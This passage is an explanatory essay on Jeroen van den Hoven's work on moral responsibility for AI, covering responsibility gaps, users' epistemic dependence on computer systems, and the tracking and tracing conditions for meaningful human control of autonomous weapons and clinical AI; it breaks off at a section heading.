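# Jeroen van den Hoven on moral responsibility and responsibility gaps in AI

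## Why might no one be responsible for harm caused by an AI system?

Jeroen van den Hoven is a philosopher of technology and University Professor at Delft University of Technology, where he directs the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. According to the biography accompanying *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, he is also founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* and a member of the European Group on Ethics and of a World Health Organization expert group on AI. His writing on responsibility ranges from 1990s essays about people who depend on computer systems to a 2024 handbook he co-edited on human control of autonomous technology.

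Much of that writing concerns cases in which a person acts through a computer system, someone comes to harm, and it is unclear who, if anyone, should answer for it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an artificial system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

### What responsibility requires

The word "responsible" has two uses that are easily confused. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) says that a person acquires backward-looking responsibility through what she has done, and that it entitles others to react to her, for instance by blaming her or demanding her reasons. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to manage a risk or bring about a result. A lifeguard has this duty throughout her shift, but her backward-looking responsibility comes into question only after a swimmer drowns, when people ask whether she did what her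 duty required.

At a European Parliament round table in November 2023, van den Hoven (2023, *AI and Ethics*) listed the conditions for backward-looking responsibility: freedom from coercion, knowledge, intention, certain mental and moral capacities, and control. He offered the list as common ground. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar list: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose.

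A person who lacks one of these has an excuse. If she could not have known that the switch was live, or if someone forced her to act, we can infer little from the harm about how she chose to treat other people, and so we have no basis for blaming her. Van den Hoven added that the excuse holds only if she did not bring the lack about herself. A driver too drunk to steer has no control when she crashes, but she gave up that control by drinking, so we can blame her for that earlier choice.

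Ignorance is harder to judge as an excuse than drunkenness, because what people ought to know changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent could reasonably be questioned then, but nobody would accept the same excuse now. A developer who says that no one could have foreseen what an AI system did is also relying on an excuse that can become unacceptable as people learn more.

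Van den Hoven drew on these conditions to define "responsible AI" as AI designed to support people who are trying to act responsibly, by keeping the conditions of responsibility in as good a state as possible. He compared the phrase to "lazy chair", which describes a chair made for people who are or feel lazy, not a chair that is itself lazy. He warned that, without special effort, AI tends to erode the conditions of responsibility. For example, he said that "human moral responsibility seems to have evaporated" when a weapon proposes targets the way an online shop proposes products and can also attack by itself.

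Van den Hoven did not argue for that last claim in the talk, which was a short address to a policy audience. The arguments for it come from two earlier papers by other philosophers.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in the journal van den Hoven edits. *The responsibility gap* begins with the ordinary rule for machines. The manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and the operating manual in effect hands control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the device on. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies the rule even to candles. Someone who burns his house down with a properly used candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The rule rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know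 the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.

Learning machines do not fit the rule because their behaviour keeps changing after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, with estimates of how hard each crossing was, and later uses them to steer. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision was based on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. In another of his cases, an elevator system that adapts to traffic leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting.

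Matthias traces this loss of control through successive programming techniques. A conventional programmer writes every line of a program and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that people cannot read directly, so they have to infer its knowledge from its behaviour. Reinforcement learning reduces control further because the system improves by trial and error while already at work, and its designer has to permit errors as part of its operation. A human supervisor cannot always make up for this loss, since some machines are too fast to follow and others have information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias thinks that society will not give such machines up and will therefore face a growing class of harms for which nobody had enough control to be held responsible.

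Two of his footnotes weaken the argument a little. In one, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive elevator without properly warning of its dangers. In the other, he dismisses statistical knowledge about a machine as useless for assigning responsibility, because a good average does not rule out an individual error. Critics have since challenged both points.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the question to war. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing with nobody accountable treats the enemy as vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, deliberately rather than through a targeting error. The system has reasons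 for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human who acted on those reasons would be tried for a war crime.

The programmers are the obvious people to blame, and Sparrow would blame them if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

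Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable, but thinks it fits badly with weapons valued for picking their own targets. If the weapon really makes the choice, the officer would be punished for a decision she did not control.

Sparrow also doubts that any machine could itself be held responsible. He thinks holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can be punished, and punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that moves us. We would also have to feel that we owed the machine amends if we found we had punished it wrongly. A machine that met this standard, he points out, would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders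 to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical because it wrongs either the victims or the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow grants that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a time, but he expects the speed of combat to force humans out of the decision. Even when a human makes the final decision, it may remain unclear who is responsible. A fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is relying on a judgement she cannot check, a problem van den Hoven began writing about in 1998.

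Matthias and Sparrow are often cited together, but they give different reasons why no one might be responsible. Matthias bases his argument on unpredictability. Sparrow says outright that unpredictability is not enough, since artillery is unpredictable too, and bases his argument on the weapon having made a choice. A successful reply to one argument can therefore leave the other unanswered.

Himmelreich argues that a commander can still have control. By his test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. The bombing of these particular soldiers may fail the test, but the risk that the mission will kill someone wrongly can pass it, provided that the commander was free not to deploy the weapon. This contradicts Matthias's dismissal of statistics, and Himmelreich's argument seems stronger.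 We blame a driver who speeds through a village for the danger she creates, whether or not she could have predicted which child would step into the road. But some risks are reasonable to take, and when one of those leads to a death, there may still be no one to blame.

Himmelreich's survey of replies cites *Responsibility for military robots*, by van den Hoven and his Delft colleague Gert-Jan Lokhorst (2012), for the view that responsibility may lie with developers. The survey gives this view only one line and does not explain how the two would answer Sparrow's reasons for not holding programmers responsible. In *Robotethiek en Robo-ethiek*, a lecture based partly on the chapter, Lokhorst (2013) described the Athenian court that tried stones and pieces of iron for homicide, and asked whether drones call for its return. He concluded that there should be no autonomous military robots, that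 trained personnel who know the Geneva Conventions must stay involved, and that the ethics of designers is decisive. The joint chapter may not contain all of these conclusions.

In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) make an argument that could support holding developers responsible. A learning robot can go beyond its programming, but the initial program still limits what it can do, and designers set those limits. Comparing the robot to a grown child therefore overstates its independence. Royakkers and Olsthoorn nonetheless place ultimate responsibility with commanders. They also report a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a sufficiently senior officer should accept the blame in advance, and that the weapon should not be used if no officer will. Such consent answers Sparrow's objection that blaming the officer would be unjust. It is less clear whether a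 person can come to deserve blame by volunteering for it.

### Four gaps where there seemed to be one

The views discussed so far concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only part of the problem. Van den Hoven did not co-write the paper, but it builds on an account of meaningful human control that he developed with Santoni de Sio. Meaningful human control is the kind of control that keeps humans responsible.

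The problem Matthias and Sparrow describe is called the culpability gap. One example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the carmaker, several software firms, other motorists whose data trained the system, a standards agency and a licensing authority were all involved, and each may have a legitimate excuse. Bureaucracies and companies produced cases like this well before machines could learn, and philosophers already called them the problem of many hands. AI systems add to the problem because they are opaque. The gap also gives people who can count on an excuse less reason to take care, and it makes victims less likely to receive compensation.

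A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their reasons to one another, whether or not anyone is being accused of anything. For example, a doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her conclusion.

A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot give the formal explanations they owe to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of welfare systems in some US states, where private contractors could not or would not disclose the reasons for mistakes. The gap arises partly because discretion has moved from case workers to programmers and data analysts, whom the public rarely sees.

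The active responsibility gap is forward-looking. It exists when the people who design, control or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy is not her job. A soldier may know his legal duties and still misuse a new weapon because nobody trained him properly or because his superiors pressured him.

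"Gap" has a broader meaning here than it did for Matthias, since it includes cases where the doctor's diagnosis is correct or the manager's product never injures anyone. This broader meaning makes it easier to see how little some popular remedies would fix.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists for treating the gap as new and intractable and looking only at culpability. In reply, they describe a commander who has enough knowledge and training to understand that a system is unpredictable but sends it on a mission anyway, causing the unlawful deaths of civilians. He is culpable because he could and should have known better. The case fits van den Hoven's proviso about self-caused excuses. It is a good answer to Matthias but is weaker against Sparrow, who had already conceded the point for weapons that are only unpredictable.

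Deflationists hold that there is no special problem. Some say that if AI reduces deaths overall, a few accidents for which no one is responsible are acceptable, but this ignores the rights of the people who bear the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue more carefully, by comparing AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and society accepts this so long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. AI could be treated the same way if its makers keep the risk as low as technology allows, both in total and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, that we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. They also fear that "as low as technology allows" leaves a moral decision to engineers. They note that courts dealing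 with medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of what was reasonable.

Technical remedies focus on explainable AI, systems whose workings people can inspect. But an explanation may reach only a few specialists, long after the event, and it doesn't give anyone the awareness or power to prevent further harm. An explanation also isn't always needed to hold someone responsible. The commander, for example, can be culpable for using an opaque system precisely because he knew it was opaque.

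Lawyers have proposed ways to settle who pays for harm, including compensation without proof of fault and even legal personhood for machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not oppose reforming liability, but they point out that such reform does not address risky conduct when there is no provable harm, and that a rich company can treat damages as a running cost. The State cannot monitor every professional decision, so in most cases good conduct depends on people who know what they owe to others and are able and willing to act on it.

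## Does relying on a machine's judgement excuse the person who relied on it?

French police officers once shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Van den Hoven discussed the case in *Moral responsibility, public office and information technology*, a 1998 chapter in a public administration handbook. The officers caused the death, but they acted on false information that they had good reason to trust and probably could not check. Van den Hoven argues that people in this position are not morally responsible for the disasters they bring about.

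Rooksby (2009) summarised this argument in *How to be a responsible slave* before criticising it. The reconstruction below is based on her summary and on van den Hoven's undated abstract, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*.

### The argument from dependence

The abstract begins with what van den Hoven calls "epistemic empowerment", the use of computers to improve human reasoning and decision-making. He accepts that information systems let people do things they otherwise could not, but he worries that people then reach conclusions they cannot assess, so that "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". Kant held that people should think for themselves, and van den Hoven asks what that could mean for someone whose work consists largely of acting on a computer's output.

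Van den Hoven describes this person's position using the philosopher John Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence. A person depends epistemically on an expert when she cannot assess a claim herself but has good reason to think that the expert has good reason for it. Hardwig, for example, relies on physicists for the truth of the theory of relativity. It would be irrational for him to reject what they tell him merely because he cannot follow the proof.

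Van den Hoven's version puts more weight on how people explain their actions. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes a passage from the chapter in which a dependent user can explain what she did and why only in terms of the system, and may have no "system independent reasons" to offer.

Hardwig has plenty of time to consult a second physicist, but people in some computerised workplaces cannot seek a second opinion. Van den Hoven calls such a workplace an epistemic niche. It meets four conditions, which he names inscrutability, pressure, error and opacity. The computers are inscrutable because their workings are inaccessible or because they do too much for anyone to monitor. Users are under pressure because they must make a decision, have very little time, and cannot call in outside expertise. The system may also contain errors that testing cannot rule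 out, such as a wrong model of the world or unpredicted behaviour caused by connecting it to other systems. Opacity follows from the other three conditions and means that users cannot check the system's reliability by questioning it, as they would a human adviser.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A user depends epistemically on a system if she has good reason to accept its output but cannot assess that output for herself.
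2. If she depends on a system in this way while working in an epistemic niche that includes it, she is epistemically enslaved to it.
3. An epistemically enslaved user does not know the grounds on which the claims she accepts are true, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
4. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do and cannot fully justify her actions to others.
5. Deciding for oneself and accounting to others are part of moral autonomy, so she lacks moral autonomy too.
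6. She is therefore not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system.

Van den Hoven supports his claim that users lose intellectual autonomy by arguing that people cannot simply choose what to believe. A user whose training taught her that the system models her field accurately will take its output to be true, so he concludes that she has no choice but to believe it.

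The argument seems to excuse the officers in the police case completely. They could not tell by looking at a car whether it was stolen. If asked why they treated the driver as a thief, they could only have pointed to the computer's listing. Yet it is hard to accept that a false database entry could remove all responsibility for shooting a man.

### Rooksby's objections

Rooksby objects first that epistemic enslavement, as van den Hoven defines it, is very common. We rely on engineers when we believe that the building we work in will not fall down. We usually lack the skill to cross-examine the experts we depend on, and they may have made mistakes that we could not detect. Almost any reliance on an expert therefore involves inscrutability and the possibility of error, and Rooksby does not regard opacity as a separate condition. Only time pressure is left to distinguish a niche from ordinary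 reliance on experts, and people often have to act quickly on expert advice. By this standard, she says, she is enslaved to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and her own glasses. If such dependence removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we ordinarily assume.

This objection is weaker than Rooksby suggests. If a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are sound, and they fail and she hits someone, we usually excuse her. So everyday dependence can excuse people, and the objection mainly undermines the idea that dependence on a computer is special. Van den Hoven could reply that the mechanic can answer for his mistake while a computer cannot, so when the computer is wrong there may be no one who is responsible. Rooksby answers that ordinary equipment also malfunctions without its designer or builder being at fault.

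In the police case, suppose a colleague had told the officers over the radio that the car was stolen. They would have depended on the colleague just as they depended on the computer. Nobody would think the colleague's word settled whether they could shoot.

Rooksby's next objection is that users do not have to believe a system's output. Perhaps we cannot choose our beliefs at will, but it does not follow that a machine can force us to believe something. A driver normally trusts her petrol gauge without being forced to. Rooksby draws on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning. An air traffic controller may have seen a plane heading for a runway that her system shows as clear. She may still believe that the runway is occupied but accept the system's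 output, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. If a crash follows, her defence is that it was rational to defer to the system, not that she had no choice.

One well-known case shows that a user can resist a system even under extreme pressure. As Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recount, a Soviet early-warning system reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had about 25 minutes before a missile might strike, and ground radar could not yet have confirmed or refuted the alarm. Although he could not inspect the system, he decided after five minutes that the alarm was probably false, partly because he thought a first strike would involve more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

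*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) also presents experimental evidence that people follow machines against their own judgement. It describes a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. This improved accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 the experts gave up a correct assessment. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but did not make them more frequent, which is awkward for an argument in which pressure helps to turn ordinary dependence into enslavement. However, the results do not establish whether the experts had changed their minds or had merely set their own beliefs aside, so they do not directly confirm Cohen's distinction.

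The distinction does not help much with the police case, because nothing we know of contradicted the listing and the officers presumably believed that the car was stolen. But it does help to separate the decision to stop the car from the decision to shoot. An officer may reasonably accept that a car is stolen for the purpose of stopping it, because a mistake will delay the driver by a few minutes. The officer would need much better evidence to accept the same listing as a reason to shoot, if a theft could justify shooting at all.

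Rooksby's remaining objection concerns what users do with the information. She grants for the sake of argument that they have no choice but to accept it, and treats enslavement as a form of the excuse of ignorance. Following the philosopher Ronald Milo, she says that ignorance excuses an act only if the agent could not have avoided the act, given her ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officers may meet the second condition, but they do not meet the first. The computer gave them information about a car but did not recommend any action. Assuming they had less deadly options, they could have avoided killing the driver while still believing that he had stolen the car. Rooksby concludes that they are answerable for the shooting even if they are not responsible for the false belief. She treats whether they also deserve blame as a further question.

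This objection defeats the argument as a general claim. An error in a machine's output can excuse an act only if the act would have been justified had the output been true. Shooting an unthreatening car thief would also have been wrong, so the error in the listing cannot excuse the officers. The case is different for a fighter pilot who fires on an aircraft that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile. Firing might have been right if the identification had been correct, and the pilot's excuse depends almost entirely on whether she was entitled to rely on it.

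The definitions in the first two steps hold, although they cover far more of ordinary life than van den Hoven seems to have intended. But it doesn't follow that a user who cannot verify an output loses her intellectual autonomy, because she may still have evidence against it and may still decide how far to rely on it. She can also still account for her actions by saying that the system is usually right and she had no reason to doubt it, which is sometimes a good account. The argument therefore supports only a narrower excuse, for users who had no usable evidence against an output and no reasonable alternative to acting on it. Rooksby herself allows that some users are not responsible.

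Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias as acting on a machine's prompts, or on the absence of prompts, despite accessible evidence to the contrary. They count evidence as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could recognise the conflict with suitable effort. An operator in a high-stakes setting who never looks at such evidence is negligent. If her workload or the design of her workplace makes the evidence practically impossible to use, her mistake is not automation bias under their definition. Failing to check an instrument on a distant screen could therefore count against an operator who had time to consult it, but not against one who didn't.

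### A duty that comes before the emergency

In the 1998 chapter, van den Hoven supplements the excuse with a forward-looking duty, building on the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of how a group's responsibilities are divided among its members. A task responsibility is an obligation to see to it that some result is achieved. A negative task responsibility is an obligation to see to it that no harm is done in achieving it. A police officer, for example, has to stop stolen cars and avoid injuring people in doing so.

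Van den Hoven argues that anyone with these obligations also has a meta-task responsibility. She must see to it that conditions make it possible to do the task, and to do it without causing harm. Because this duty concerns her working conditions, it applies before she has to make any particular decision.

This difference in timing makes the excuse only partial. Suppose that an officer had no choice but to rely on a false listing when he stopped a car. He may still have known for months that the listings were often out of date and that patrols had no quick way to confirm them. If he never reported the problem, his ignorance that night results partly from that failure. The reasoning resembles van den Hoven's later proviso about self-caused excuses. It also means that an enslaved user can remain answerable even though she could not have checked the system during the emergency.

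Users who cannot inspect a system or detect its errors can hardly guarantee that it is safe to use, but they can fulfil part of the duty without technical knowledge. Rooksby points out that most employees do not spend all their working hours in an epistemic niche. Between emergencies they can notice odd results, recognise that their employer is creating needless time pressure, and report both. She still thinks that van den Hoven places too much of the burden on individual users and too little on the organisations that employ them.

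In his abstract, van den Hoven assigns meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users. In the police case, the people who maintained the listings could probably have done more to prevent the error than the officers could. A user's partial excuse therefore does not have to leave a responsibility gap, since the rest of the responsibility may belong to someone who failed to make the work safe. But if everyone took reasonable care and the error still got through, nobody can be blamed for failing in this duty.

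### The doctor who cannot justify disagreeing

Van den Hoven returned to the argument in a different form 25 years later, in his 2023 talk. He said that people may come to depend on AI for knowledge so heavily that they cannot overrule a system without taking a moral risk they cannot justify at that moment. He described a person in this position as "effectively reduced to a component of the system".

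The earlier argument needed the user to believe the output, and Rooksby could reply that the user might doubt it. This argument applies even if she does, because a doubt she cannot support is not enough to justify overruling the system when someone else will suffer if she is wrong.

Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*, apply this reasoning to medicine. One of their examples is an intensive care system that predicts circulatory failure so that doctors can intervene promptly. They argue that doctors have a prima facie moral reason to follow the most advanced support available, though other reasons can outweigh it. A doctor needs solid independent grounds to depart from the system's output, but she often cannot find them at the bedside because the system is opaque to her and she has to act quickly. If she ignores a warning and the patient collapses,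 she will have only a hunch to offer in her defence.

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, distinguish a clinician's epistemic dependence on a machine-learning system from harmful epistemic dependence. On their definition, dependence becomes harmful when the clinician's inability to assess an output on the spot creates a moral obligation to comply with it, because not complying would be a risk she could not justify "then and there". The definition does not require that any patient be injured. A doctor can be harmfully dependent on a system whose recommendations are all correct, because the definition concerns how the system's role in her work affects her judgement.

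A person who cannot check a system's output is obliged to follow it only if there is also good reason to think that following it will generally turn out better than not following it, taking into account the harm done by each kind of error. Someone who cannot assess a fortune-teller's prediction, for example, has no duty to act on it. Pozzi and van den Hoven appeal to the system's being the most advanced support available, but the most advanced system may still be unreliable for the patient in question. If the system produces many false alarms and the treatment is dangerous, a doctor might be able to justify waiting even though she cannot say what is wrong with this particular warning. The argument is most convincing where a system has a strong record with similar patients and delay is likely to be fatal.

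Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that epistemically enslaved users lose their status as autonomous moral persons. The obligation, where it exists, supports a weaker conclusion, because only a moral agent can have a moral obligation. A doctor who ought to follow the system's recommendation is still a moral agent, even if she can defend only one course of action. If the recommendation is wrong and the patient dies, she can say that following it was the right decision given what she knew, without claiming that she was incapable of acting responsibly. Rooksby offered a similar defence on behalf of the air traffic controller.

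Pozzi and van den Hoven's description of the loss falls between these positions. They call such doctors "de facto fully epistemically and morally dependent", but also say that they have "very little space" to think critically and take genuine moral responsibility. Since that leaves some space, the more plausible reading is that these doctors keep the capacity for responsibility but get few opportunities to exercise it.

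The newer argument also avoids the problem the French case posed for the older one. The officers would not have taken an unjustifiable moral risk by holding their fire, since letting a suspected car thief drive away is easy to defend. So the listing did not oblige them to shoot, and the argument does not excuse them.

For the doctor, some of the damage may come from how the workplace treats other evidence. Pozzi and van den Hoven mention systems that predict whether a patient will misuse opioids. Doctors may believe these systems over the patient, whose testimony could give them an independent reason to question the prediction. If a doctor dismisses that testimony because the system has produced a score, she makes herself more dependent on the system than she has to be.

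Pozzi and colleagues propose designing the epistemic niche differently as a remedy. According to the 2023 commentary, designers have a second-order responsibility to create working conditions that protect doctors' autonomy and responsibility. Doctors share this second-order responsibility, individually and collectively, and must monitor their working conditions. This is recognisably the 1998 idea of meta-task responsibility, with more of the burden on the people who build the system.

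Buijsman and Veluwenkamp had already recommended one form that such a design could take, which is to give users "defeaters", information that counts against relying on an output. A defeater can show that the system is unreliable in a particular case, or it can provide independent evidence that the output is false. In intensive care, a warning that the patient differs greatly from those in the training data, or a separate measurement that conflicts with the prediction, could give the doctor the grounds she needs to disagree.

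Making the system transparent would not be enough. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that chooses between two answers by flipping a coin. A user could understand it perfectly and still have no idea whether its answer was correct, because she would have no information from outside the algorithm.

The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes had such information when they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The plane was climbing, whereas an attacking aircraft would have been descending. But the screens showing this were far from the ones the crew were using to track its flight path, and the operators missed it. A defeater has to reach the decision-maker in time for her to use it.

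Even then, she may not act on it, as the pathologists' willingness to abandon correct assessments suggests. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also concede that a user with defeaters usually still depends on the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the people, institutions and machines that together produce the decision. The doctor can use a second measurement to question the first, but she may have no better way to check the second. Defeaters can still restore her ability to disagree for a reason, if the hospital gives her enough time to consider it.

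## When do humans stay in control of an autonomous system?

A doctor in intensive care can decide whether to act on a system's warning, but other systems act without human approval. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions, tracking and tracing, that such a system must meet for humans to remain responsible for what it does. According to the paper's statement of contributions, van den Hoven first conceived the approach and wrote the section on tracking and part of the section on tracing, while Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing.

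### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), van den Hoven and his five co-authors credit the phrase's prominence to the British organisation Article 36, which from 2013 circulated papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. They report that many states welcomed the phrase, partly because it left room for some autonomy in weapons and did not require them to define "autonomy".

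But nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that keeping a human "in the loop", so that a person has to approve what the machine does or can stop it, does not guarantee control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to every attack but lacks the information and options to influence any of them. Even a person with real power over the machine may not understand what it can do. Naming an officer to take the blame does not help either. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so convicting an officer who lacked them would be unfair and probably difficult.

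They also deny that control requires a human close to the action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. On the 2018 account, a commander can exercise control through a much earlier decision if she stands in the right relation to what the weapon then does.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the debate about free will to describe that relation. Some philosophers think people are responsible only if their decisions don't have ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for decisions that do have such causes, if the decisions come about in the right way. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the control this requires "guidance control" and divide it into two parts.

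Control requires, in part, that the process by which a person decides be moderately responsive to reasons. It must let her recognise strong reasons for or against an act, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in danger in the street may recognise that he ought to help, yet find it extremely difficult to act on that reason because his phobia keeps him in the house.

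The process must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by seeing, based on her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may blame or praise her for this. A brainwashed person can respond to reasons and still fail this test. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes it, because she knows the coin is random and has chosen to rely on it.

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who argue that the mind extends into the body and its surroundings. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act, so they can ask whether the whole arrangement of operators, interfaces and software responds to reasons, and whether anyone can count its behaviour as her own. They use guidance control for this purpose without claiming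 it is the best general theory of responsibility.

### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software and machinery separates the person from the effect. Van den Hoven's section uses Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what "respond" means.

Nozick argued that a justified, true belief may still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer about to win the Wimbledon final and switches off. Rain has in fact stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later he wins this year's match as well. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it would vary with the facts. Applied to a military system that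 reports whether children are present at a target, this gives two conditionals:

- If children were not present, the system would not indicate that they were.
- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.

Both conditionals concern what would happen if things were different, so a run of correct answers does not prove that a system tracks anything. The paper's example is an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system that works with probabilities can satisfy the conditionals without being perfect, and people have to decide how much reliability each purpose requires.

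To stay under human control, a system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would then have to change too.

Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. If a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than the tank contains, a crew that knows this can correct for it, so their beliefs follow the real fuel level. A new crew that hasn't been told will overestimate their fuel. An organisation can therefore lose control of a system without altering it, by replacing the people who know its faults.

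The definition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit against its driver's wishes may still be under human control, because it responds to legislators' reasons. People can therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it.

### Tracing

A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to her decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, we would trace responsibility to that person instead. Philosophers have mostly used tracing to connect one person's actions at different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to chains of people and machines, where responsibility can trace back to a user who neglected a meta-task responsibility.

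The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects because of her role.

This is a lot to ask of a military commander. The paper cites a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An official procedure that requires a general to weigh all this does not make her able to do so.

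### Unlawful attacks and honest mistakes

A system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control. It responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her. She also understands the weapon and her own position, so she is culpable.

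In another of their cases, everyone means well but control is missing. The programmers know the weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume commanders will decide wisely. The commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, because they have too little training or experience with it. Since nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, the paper concludes that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

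That conclusion seems too generous to the programmers. Tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand, and programmers who know about a serious limitation can surely see that others may blame them for not making it clear to users, so failing to feel responsible is a poor excuse. The case is more convincing as an explanation of how accidents happen. This fits another purpose the paper gives to tracing, which is to ensure that somebody in the chain is able and motivated to prevent harm, so that there is less to blame anyone for afterwards.

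In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the time could not track the reasoning that the laws of war require, such as whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The robots also could not adjust to all the morally relevant features of a battlefield, where some civilians may appear to be taking part in armed resistance. They concluded that a robot able to start an attack there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control. This conclusion depends on the technology of 2018 as well as on the two conditions. They allowed that future weapons might be under such control, given technical and institutional progress and suitable limits on their use.

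The verdict seems inconsistent with the case of the unlawful attack. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians would be out of control if the commander using it wanted to spare them, but under control if the commander did not care. That may be defensible, since the weapon can still serve a commander who does not need it to recognise civilians. But it means we cannot apply the tracking condition until we know which reasons matter.

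### Which reasons should a system track?

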